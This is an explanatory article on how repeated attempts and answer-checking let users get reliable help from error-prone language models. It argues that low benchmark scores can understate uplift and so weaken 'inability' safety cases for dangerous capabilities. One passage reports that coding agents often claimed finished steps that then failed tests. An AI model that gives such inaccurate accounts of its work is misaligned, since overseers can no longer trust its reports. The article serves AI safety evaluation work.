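# How skilled users can get reliable help from unreliable AI models, and what this means for claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous

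## Inability arguments, uplift and the difference between producing and checking an answer

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a different answer each time a user asks the same question, and many of those answers may be wrong. The model may still be useful to someone who can recognise a right answer. Suppose a programmer asks for ten versions of a function that counts the working days between two dates. Nine are broken. For example, one mishandles leap years and another crashes when both dates fall in the same week. The programmer runs all ten through a short test program, using pairs of dates for which the programmer already knows the answer. Only the tenth version passes, so the programmer gets a working function despite the nine failures.

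People already select and check model outputs. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex can produce several responses to one task so the user can pick the best, according to *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a post on the company's community forum. Mathematicians run model-written proofs through Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and programmers run tests on model-written code, as Cunningham notes in *LLM verification* (2025).

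Each of the programmer's ten versions is a *candidate*, one of several outputs for the same question. *Per-attempt accuracy*, written $p$, is the share of attempts that are correct, either on one question or averaged over a test. In the programmer's case it is 0.1. The *checker*, called a verifier in technical papers, is the person, test or program that accepts or rejects a candidate.

The working-days example is harmless, but the same process matters for safety because AI developers have defended releasing their models by pointing to low scores on tests of harmful skills, and such a score usually reflects a low $p$.

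### From a low score to a claim of safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries use them, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how AI developers might do the same. The simplest argument it describes is the *inability argument*, that a model is safe because it is not capable of causing serious harm or helping anyone cause it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from arguments that the model is capable of harm but that safeguards, or its own good behaviour, will prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes inability as the argument people make implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

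An inability argument uses a model's low test score to conclude that the model is safe. Suppose a developer worries that a model might help an amateur find weaknesses in the computers behind critical infrastructure. Nobody can test this on a real power grid, so the developer uses a stand-in, such as puzzles from a hacking competition in which a hidden string of characters proves that the solver got in. The model solves few of them. In the next step, which Goemans and colleagues call substitution, the claim "the model fails these puzzles" takes the place of "the model is poor at finding weaknesses", on the assumption that the puzzles and the test conditions resemble the real thing. The developer then concludes that the model cannot help the amateur. The template is more careful than this sketch. Its thresholds should reflect what unaided people of different skill levels achieve, and its possible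 tests include experiments with human users.

Everyday versions of the argument are cruder. In one, described in Transformer's article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (about January 2025), a model that does badly on a biology quiz could hardly help create a bioweapon. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the publication that the labs implicitly relied on low benchmark scores in this way. Google DeepMind's case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro openly cited the model's limited reliability. Zach Stein-Perlman's 2025 post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes the company's explanation that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". But a model that enables progress inconsistently still enables it some of the time, and a capable user may be able to make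 use of that.

The inability argument mostly no longer applies to the strongest models in biology and cybersecurity. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began saying that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities, but that safeguards kept them safe (Stein-Perlman, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*). Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models were approaching perfect marks on most public multiple-choice biorisk tests. When the biosecurity group SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model beat every expert human score on the group's fixed question sets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

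The same document still puts all three below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which is a claim of inability. The AI Security Institute also expects safety cases built on safeguards to include an inability claim, because a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

Where misuse is the worry, an inability argument has to rule out *uplift*, the increase in what a person can achieve with the model over what the same person achieves without it. The term has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it presupposes an improvement that trials do not always find, and partly because safety researchers focus on gains that add to risk while researchers on human performance mean any measurable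 gain. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and recommends deriving the measure from an explicit risk model that specifies who the person is, their resources and their goals. Goemans and colleagues do this for hacking. In their template, a model uplifts a technical non-expert if it raises their performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice or above.

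Uplift belongs to a person working with a model, and per-attempt accuracy belongs to the model alone. To get from one to the other, somebody has to say what the person does with the outputs. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to estimate the link from data, with a regression of the form

$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

where $U$ is the uplift, each $BM_i$ is a score on a public benchmark, and each coefficient $\beta_i$ gives the change in uplift that goes with a change in that score. This could save a lot of expensive trials. The coefficients would carry over, though, only to users who handle wrong answers about as well as the people in the original trials did.

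The way a developer counts attempts can also change a model's score, sometimes by a lot. According to Stein-Perlman, DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research skills, with a single attempt per task. When the company recalculated to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. The higher score does not show whether a user would have known which attempt was the good one.

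A model that is usually wrong can still give real help if a right answer appears often enough among the outputs a user collects and the user is good enough at recognising it. A claim that a model is safe because it scored low therefore has to account for both.

### Why checking is often easier than producing

Being able to recognise a right answer is useful because it often takes far less work than finding one. A finished sudoku can be verified with 27 quick checks, one for each row, column and box, to confirm that each contains every digit once. Filling in the grid means trying digits against all of those constraints together. Factorisation is an extreme case. John D. Cook's post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair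 takes a split second. The post applies the point to generative AI, which it calls notoriously unreliable, and says this unreliability is tolerable where checking an answer is far easier than generating it.

Researchers call this difference in difficulty the *generator–verifier gap*. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that producing a solution requires searching a vast space of possibilities, which checking one does not. Anyone with a checker can build a generator from it by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the gap is the extra computation this search takes. Whether a clever enough method could in general avoid the search is the P versus NP question, an open problem in computer science, and most specialists expect the answer to be no.

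A model that is right one time in ten is a very good search tool. Finding a working function by guessing its text at random would take longer than the age of the universe. With the model, it takes perhaps a dozen tries, provided the model's mistakes vary from one try to the next.

The gap between producing and checking an answer has several sources. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish a computational gap, as in sudoku and factorisation, from a factual gap, the difference between recalling a name and picking it out of a list, and an aesthetic gap, as when people recognise great prose that they could never write. To measure the factual gap in language models, they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tracked when each model could supply the fact and when it could judge a statement of it. Judging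 came first in every model family. For part of training, a model could judge well above chance while producing almost no right answers. They add that judging is harder when the wrong answers are more plausible. If the question is which city is the capital of France, "Banana" is easier to reject than "London", and a language model's mistakes tend to be plausible ones like "London".

*Hard2Verify* (2025) looked at much harder material. It had three models judge their own solutions to advanced mathematics problems, step by step, and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. The models' verdicts matched the annotators' more often than the models' steps were correct, with exceptions on a few problems. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a checker can match the annotators often without being able to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. If only 30% of the steps are correct,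 a checker that rejects every step agrees with the annotators 70% of the time. Davidson and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the score of a checker that always gives the more common verdict. Where one candidate in ten is wrong, a checker must be right more than 90% of the time to count as useful on their measure.

The gap between producing and checking an answer helps less when the check is someone's judgement of quality rather than an exact test. *Rubric Curriculum RL* cautions that choosing by such a judgement raises the expected quality of the chosen answer but does not guarantee that it is correct.

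### What makes an answer easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei set out the conditions for easy checking in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He lists five:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
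5. Continuous reward: the checker can rank solutions by how good they are.

The programmer's test meets the first four. It fails the fifth if it only shows whether each version passes, and Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have the same shortcoming.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the results. Training involves huge numbers of checks, so speed and scale matter a great deal. A person choosing among ten candidate answers can accept a check that takes ten minutes. Objective truth and low noise still matter as much as in training, because a noisy check lets wrong answers through. Ranking the candidates is useful when none is right but one is close.

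If the law holds, it also suggests on which tasks a model can remain useful but usually wrong for a long time. Training should raise accuracy fastest on tasks with instant, automatic checks, so a low $p$ on those tasks should be temporary. It would last longer on tasks where a check is practical for one person but too slow for training, such as a car repair that the owner can judge only by driving the car for a day.

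People can also make checking easier by doing some of the work beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key, which makes marking a competition problem trivial, and a good set of test cases, which spares a programmer from reading the code. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps with checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but an obscure player still has to be checked some other way. The programmer's quick test also took advance work, since somebody had to write it and know the right answer for some pairs of dates.

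Benchmarks also depend on an answer key, which the examiner uses to compute a model's accuracy. A user with a real problem has no key, since a user who had one would not need the model, and must recognise the right answer some other way.

### When checking is as hard as producing, or harder

Some answers take about as much work to check as to produce. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less means adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own. Other answers take longer to check than to produce. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence (Wei's example is bison and broccoli), but learning whether it benefits people in general would take years. Asking the model for ten diets does not help, because the user then has ten diets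 to test, each of which takes years. The same problem applies to any advice whose results appear only months after someone acts on it.

A long argument with one hidden flaw poses a different problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a paper on having two AI systems debate a question, describes an extreme case. One debater splits a claim into many smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can feasibly compute which one. The paper's example involves a large number that is the product of two primes and very hard to factor. A debater might argue that the number is prime because it has no divisors in a first range of values, none in a second, and so on through thousands of ranges. Both debaters can quickly show that the number is not prime, so they know that one of the steps is wrong, but they would have to find a factor to identify it. A user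 in this position can reject the whole argument but cannot repair it. Without an independent test of the conclusion, the user could not confidently reject it either.

The examples that make checking look easy are somewhat selective. Sudoku and factorisation belong to NP, a class of problems that computer scientists define, roughly, by how quickly one can check a solution. Outside that class, checking an answer can be far harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

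How easy an answer is to check can depend on what the user wants to know. Someone who claims that a piece of software has a security flaw can usually demonstrate it, and a colleague can quickly confirm the demonstration. To confirm a claim that the software has no flaws, the colleague would have to check all of it. A model that is usually wrong about flaws may therefore be a real help to someone who needs to find one, but nearly useless to someone who needs to be sure that none are left.

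## How often several attempts contain a correct answer

With $p = 0.1$, the programmer who asked for ten versions of a function would get one correct version on average, but about a third of such batches contain none and some contain two or three. *Coverage* is the probability that at least one of $k$ candidates is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which one. Papers on code generation call it pass@k.

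To calculate coverage for one question, start with the chance that everything fails. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and ten attempts, coverage is 65%. Twenty attempts raise it to 88%, and 29 raise it to 95%. For small $p$, reaching 95% takes roughly $3/p$ attempts, so a model that is right one time in a thousand needs about 3,000.

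The formula holds only if $p$ stays the same from one attempt to the next and no attempt influences another. A user comes close to this by sending the same prompt in a fresh conversation each time. Typing "try again" in the same conversation breaks the condition, because the model's earlier answers are then part of its input. Extra attempts also help only if the answers vary. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so ten attempts are little more likely than one to include a correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that one model did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single attempt and at 0.8 with a hundred. A tester who measures accuracy at the best setting for one attempt may therefore underestimate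 how often a hundred attempts would include a correct answer.

### Estimating coverage from a limited number of attempts

Nobody knows $p$ exactly. A tester runs the model $n$ times on a question and counts the number of correct attempts, $c$. The obvious next step is to put $c/n$ into the formula in place of $p$, but Chen and colleagues showed that this gives a biased estimate. They proposed another, which has become standard:

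$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts out of $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of those picks that contain only wrong attempts. The fraction is the chance that $k$ randomly picked attempts are all wrong.

Suppose a model makes five attempts and gets one right, and the tester wants to estimate the coverage of two attempts. Five attempts make ten possible pairs, and six of those pairs leave out the correct attempt, so the estimate is $1 - 6/10$, or 40%. Putting $p = 0.2$ into the first formula gives 36%, which is too low because that calculation allows the same attempt to appear twice in a pair.

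The estimator is right on average but can be very noisy when $n$ is close to $k$. If $n$ equals $k$, it gives either 0% or 100%. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem to estimate coverage for up to 100 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns about a cruder mistake, in which testers set $n$ to the number of test cases for a single program instead of the number of attempts at writing it.

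Estimating a whole curve of accuracy against $k$ takes far more data. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied curves for the answer that a checker scores highest, and their method also works for coverage. On 100 questions, 64 answers to each are enough for an unbiased estimate of all 64 points on the curve. A standard design needs 192,000 answers to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every point lies within about three percentage points of the truth, while their design needed 79,133. They found that at 64 attempts, about three quarters of the variance in whether the chosen answer was right came from differences between questions, and the rest came from luck within a question.

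### Why an average score does not determine coverage

The coverage formula applies to one question, but a benchmark score is an average over many. Suppose a model scores 10% on each of three tests. On the first, it has a 10% chance of solving each question. On the second, it has a 20% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest. On the third, it always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the others.

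| How the 10% arises | Coverage at 10 attempts | Coverage at 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has $p = 0.1$ | 65% | almost 100% |
| Half have $p = 0.2$, the rest 0 | 45% | 50% |
| A tenth have $p = 1$, the rest 0 | 10% | 10% |

For a given average score, coverage is highest when all the questions are equally hard, because an extra attempt doesn't raise coverage if the model has already solved the question or can never solve it. Coverage is lowest when the model either always or never solves each question. With an average score of 10%, coverage at ten attempts can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 65%, depending on how difficulty varies across the questions.

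*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. The model's average success rate is 27% per attempt. Based on its success rates on the individual problems, ten attempts at each would include a correct answer for 61% of them. If all the problems were equally hard, the figure would be 96%. The model almost never solves 44 of the problems, or 34% of the set, which accounts for nearly all of the 35-point difference.

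Someone with a single question does not know in advance whether the model can ever solve it, but each failure makes that less likely. In the test where half the questions have $p = 0.2$ and the model can never solve the rest, a given question has a 50% chance of being solvable before the first attempt. After ten failures that chance is down to about 10%, and an eleventh attempt has only a 2% chance of success.

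It therefore matters whether the user needs one particular answer or can take whichever answers come easily. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of spending a fixed number of attempts on many problems. Staying with each problem until it is solved works badly, because one very hard problem can use up all the remaining attempts. The paper proves that the best strategy is to try each problem once, then go round again through those that remain. This holds even with an unreliable checker, as long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Someone looking for a bug in any of a hundred programs can use this strategy, but someone who needs one particular program to work cannot.

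### Coverage over thousands of attempts

The best-known measurements of coverage at large $k$ come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in sets of mathematics and programming problems. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

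The mathematics figures probably overstate the models' ability somewhat. Brown and colleagues counted an attempt as correct if its final answer was right, and when the answer is a small whole number, thousands of attempts will include some lucky guesses. The programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass tests.

Repeated attempts with a cheap model can also cost less than one attempt with a stronger model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model produced at least one correct solution for 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite issues, at a total cost of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

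More attempts did not always help. The Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues point out that any model with some chance of producing every possible text would reach full coverage with unlimited attempts. A claim about coverage is therefore useful only if it states the number of attempts.

Coverage in these experiments often followed a power law, in which multiplying the number of attempts by ten divides the share of unsolved problems by about the same factor each time. This is surprising because on a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls much faster. At $p = 0.1$, ten attempts all fail 35% of the time, and a hundred all fail about 0.003% of the time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the data for the Pythia models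 on 128 MATH problems and found that the failure rate fell exponentially on every problem and that only the average across problems followed a power law.

Their explanation is that the benchmark contains many problems on which $p$ is tiny. Let $D(p)$ describe how common each value of $p$ is among the problems. The share still unsolved after $k$ attempts is the average chance of total failure:

$$\text{unsolved share} = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, D(p)\, dp$$

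When $k$ is large, the model has almost certainly solved every problem whose $p$ is well above $1/k$. Nearly all of what remains comes from problems with $p$ around $1/k$ or below, so the unsolved share depends on how many such problems there are. If $D(p)$ is close to $Cp^{\,b-1}$ for small $p$, where $C$ and $b$ are positive constants, the integral works out to

$$\text{unsolved share} \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

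where $\Gamma(b)$ is a number that depends only on $b$. For example, if every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally common, then $b = 1$ and the unsolved share is exactly $1/(k+1)$, which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. A smaller $b$ means more very hard problems. With $b = 0.3$, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share. Meir and colleagues, drawing on earlier measurements, say that values below 1 are the more common case for language models.

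Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires this pile-up of problems near $p = 0$. The proof does not explain why benchmarks contain so many very hard problems, or guarantee that the power law continues to hold as attempts increase. If the model has no chance at all on some problems, coverage levels off below 100%, and a power law fitted to the early attempts will overestimate coverage at higher numbers of attempts. Iyengar found something similar by treating 175 different software agents as 175 attempts at the same 500 issues. All the agents failed on 26 of the issues, and the power law overestimated coverage at high numbers of attempts every time.

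### Measurements on frontier agents in 2026

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, running programs and editing files. One attempt can take hours, so testers usually run only a few. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models four attempts at each of 69 long software projects. Each project has 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code, and an attempt succeeds only if every step passes. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models four attempts at each of 250 defensive tasks, in which the agent must find and repair security flaws without being told what or where they are. The table shows some of the results from both papers. The last column applies the coverage formula to the average score, as if all the tasks were equally hard.

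| Benchmark | Model | One attempt | Four attempts | Four attempts, if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step SWE | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56% |
| Multi-step SWE | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 54% |
| Multi-step SWE | Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 35% |
| Multi-step SWE | GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 35% |
| CWE-bench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 99% |
| CWE-bench | GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 98% |
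| CWE-bench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 97% |

Coverage is well below the equal-difficulty figure in every row, and a less accurate model can have higher coverage. Fable 5.1 succeeded in about 49 of its 276 attempts at the software projects, but solved only 17 different projects. Gemini 4 Argon had about 28 successes and solved 19, though a gap of two projects could easily be luck. The same reversal appears on the larger security benchmark, where the gap is also tiny. On most tasks there, GPT-6 Astra either passed all four attempts or failed all four, and it had mixed results on only 44. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had mixed results on 92, so it gained more from retries and ended slightly ahead.

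An attempt cost $0.04 on average with the DeepSeek model and $3.87 with Astra. Someone who can recognise a good repair could make four attempts per task with the DeepSeek model for about $0.16 and solve more tasks than with a single Astra attempt at each.

With so few attempts, luck can make retries look more valuable than they are. *CUA-SWE* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-building tasks (37.9%) on its first attempt, 17 (58.6%) within two and 18 (62.1%) within three. It solved ten of those 18 on every attempt and the other eight once or twice. Its average success rate over the three attempts was therefore between 44% and 53%. The first attempt was unlucky, and this explains part of the jump from one attempt to two.

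With only a few attempts, it is also hard to tell a task the model cannot do from one it rarely does. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding model failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. The paper notes that a task with a 10% chance of success per run ($p = 0.1$) would stay unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time. Most of the 83 tasks seem to be much harder than that, because modified versions of the agent made another 664 runs at them and succeeded in only ten.

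Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) describes a longer check of the same kind. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch took ten that GPT-5 had failed in 32 earlier attempts and ran it 100 more times on each, and it failed every time. A single problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt ($p = 0.01$) has about a 27% chance of going unsolved in 132 attempts. But if all ten had been that easy, the 1,000 new attempts would have produced about ten correct answers. The problems were out of GPT-5's practical reach with that many attempts, though later models may be able to solve them.

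### Finding the correct candidate

Coverage is the success rate of a user who always recognizes a correct answer among the attempts. Chen and colleagues compare it to selection by an oracle that already knows the tests. Codex-S, an early OpenAI code-writing model, solved 37.7% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt, and its coverage with 100 attempts was 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the candidate whose words the model assigned the highest probability on average, the success rate was 44.5%. The difference between coverage and the success rate after selection is the *selection loss*, here 33 percentage points.

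Extra attempts can increase this loss. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then chose answers by majority vote or with reward models, which are trained to score answers. The accuracy of the method that gained most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. The added coverage came from problems on which a correct answer is very rare, and a majority vote will not select an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts.

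To benefit from that coverage, a user needs a check that can pick out one correct candidate among hundreds of wrong ones and is fast enough to run on all of them. At $p = 0.001$, the user has to check 1,000 candidates on average to find the first correct one. That would take about 17 minutes with a test program that runs in a second, but about 170 hours for a person who spends ten minutes on each candidate.

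The agent's own account of its work is a weak substitute for such a check. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the agents mostly could not see the tests that decided each result. When an agent reported that it had finished a step and mentioned no shortcoming, the step still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative. Its steps failed 26% of the time after such reports, compared with 43% overall.

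## Why repeated attempts fail together

A user with no good way to check candidate answers may trust the one that comes up most often. This works when the right answer repeats and the wrong ones vary, but it can fail when a model keeps making the same mistake or when different models share it. Errors are called *correlated* when they recur across attempts or models more often than independent errors would.

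Mistakes shared across attempts cause two problems. Suppose a programmer asks a model for ten versions of a function that counts working days, and eight of them make the same mistake about leap years. The programmer then has at most three different candidates to choose from and, without a test program, might take the agreement between the eight as a sign that they are right.

For independent attempts at a single question, the coverage formula already accounts for the lack of variety, because whatever leads the model to make the same mistake eight times in ten also keeps $p$ low on that question. Repetition can save time, since a user who has rejected an answer once can reject its copies without checking them again. False confirmation is harder to deal with, because a user who keeps seeing the same wrong answer may believe it and stop looking.

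### Repeated errors within one model

A model can give the same answer across many attempts and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used data from 53 students on a graduate computing course, who put each of their assigned questions to OpenAI models 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 in 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated its answers less often and was slightly more accurate.

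For every model and type of prompt that Ding examined, answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right, but the relationship was weak. It was weakest on GPQA for GPT-4.1 and for the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano.

Different prompts did not reliably remove the errors. The students wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions GPT-4.1 kept repeating a wrong answer for every student who tried the question (2.5 students per question on average). Some of this repetition depended on the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of them, so a user can expose some false agreement by reordering the options. Ding also notes that a few GPQA questions seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would make some of the repeated "errors"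 right.

Raising the temperature makes answers vary more, but much of the added variety may be new mistakes. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) raised the temperature of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.2 to 1.0. Coverage, the share of problems that at least one of 30 attempts got right, went up. The most common answer was right no more often, because the extra variety produced different wrong answers.

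Training may also narrow the range of answers. In reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, developers reward a model for each attempt that passes an automatic check. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a 70% probability on "yes" and 30% on "no". Its best policy for a single attempt is to say "yes" every time, but if the correct answer is "no", further attempts no longer help.

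Across a benchmark, this could raise accuracy while lowering coverage. Suppose a model starts with a 20% chance of answering each question correctly, and training raises that chance to 60% on half the questions but lowers it to zero on the rest. Accuracy rises from 20% to 30%, while coverage at ten attempts falls from 89% to 50%. A developer can check for this by comparing coverage over many attempts before and after training, since comparing single attempts would show only the improvement.

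Some evidence suggests that real training makes a model's attempts more alike. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which training for single-attempt accuracy reduced the variation between attempts. Ding points out that such training could explain why GPT-4.1 repeated itself more than a smaller model in the same family without being more accurate, but did not test this. On the security benchmark CWE-bench, GPT-6 Astra mostly passed or failed all four attempts at a task. This fits the same pattern, but it could also mean that the model had simply become reliable on the easier tasks.

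Any narrowing may be partly avoidable. Shah and colleagues put a strategy number in the prompt and rewarded the model for making its answers depend on that number. On school mathematics problems, this raised coverage by about three percentage points for two small open models without lowering their single-attempt accuracy, but a third model got worse.

### The effective number of attempts

Survey statisticians deal with a similar problem. Interviews with ten members of one family reveal less about a town than interviews with ten strangers, and a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish estimates how much less. Applied to attempts, it starts from the share of $k$ attempts that are correct. If the attempts are independent, the variance of that share is $p(1-p)/k$. If the results of any two attempts have correlation $\rho$, the variance is larger:

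$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The *effective number of attempts* is the number of independent attempts that would give the same variance:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Every attempt counts in full when $\rho = 0$, but all of them together count as one when $\rho = 1$, because they always succeed or fail together. For values in between, the effective number of attempts cannot exceed $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten attempts count as about 1.8, and a million still count as fewer than two.

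The same formula applies to several models that each answer once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 questions, and about one in eleven of those answers was wrong. Kohli estimates that nine independent voters of the same accuracy would be wrong in about one in ten thousand unanimous answers.

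The effective number works for averages and votes, but it can give badly wrong estimates of coverage. If every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally common on a benchmark, the average score is 50% and $\rho$ is 1/3, so a hundred attempts count as 2.9. With 2.9 attempts, the coverage formula predicts that 13% of the questions remain unsolved, but the true figure is 1%. The method can also overestimate coverage. If half the questions have $p = 0.2$ and the rest have $p = 0$, it predicts that coverage will approach 61% with unlimited attempts, but the true limit is 50%.

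The method fails because $\rho$ describes a whole set of questions, and much of it can come from differences in difficulty. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that for independent attempts by one model,

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p$ over the questions. Sending each prompt in a fresh conversation therefore does not bring $\rho$ down to zero. Someone with a single question still faces that question's own $p$, and the ordinary coverage formula applies. Shah and colleagues, who also use the effective number for repeated attempts, call it a crude heuristic.

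### Errors that different models share

Asking another company's model doesn't fully solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

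Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. A user who consults the two best models may therefore get less independent confirmation than expected, even if different companies developed them.

Even models with nothing in common would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys are mistaken. Ding used a stricter comparison on 46 GPQA questions, which allowed for each model's preference for certain letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of the questions and chose the same wrong option on ten. Letter preferences alone would have produced about five matches. The result for GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar.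 Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, matched GPT-4.1 on six of the twelve questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. Both companies' models tended to repeat these shared wrong answers from one attempt to the next, so a user who ran each model several times would have seen agreement within and between them.

The samples in that comparison are tiny, but *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found the same tendency among 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA. After adjusting for how popular each wrong answer was among the other models, agreement between pairs of models averaged around 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Part of the agreement above chance comes from questions that are hard for both models, which makes them fail together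 whether or not they tend to make the same mistake.

The highest figure comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They report that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They do not say how they calculated this, so it is not directly comparable with the 60% from Kim and colleagues. For example, if they took the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, any question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

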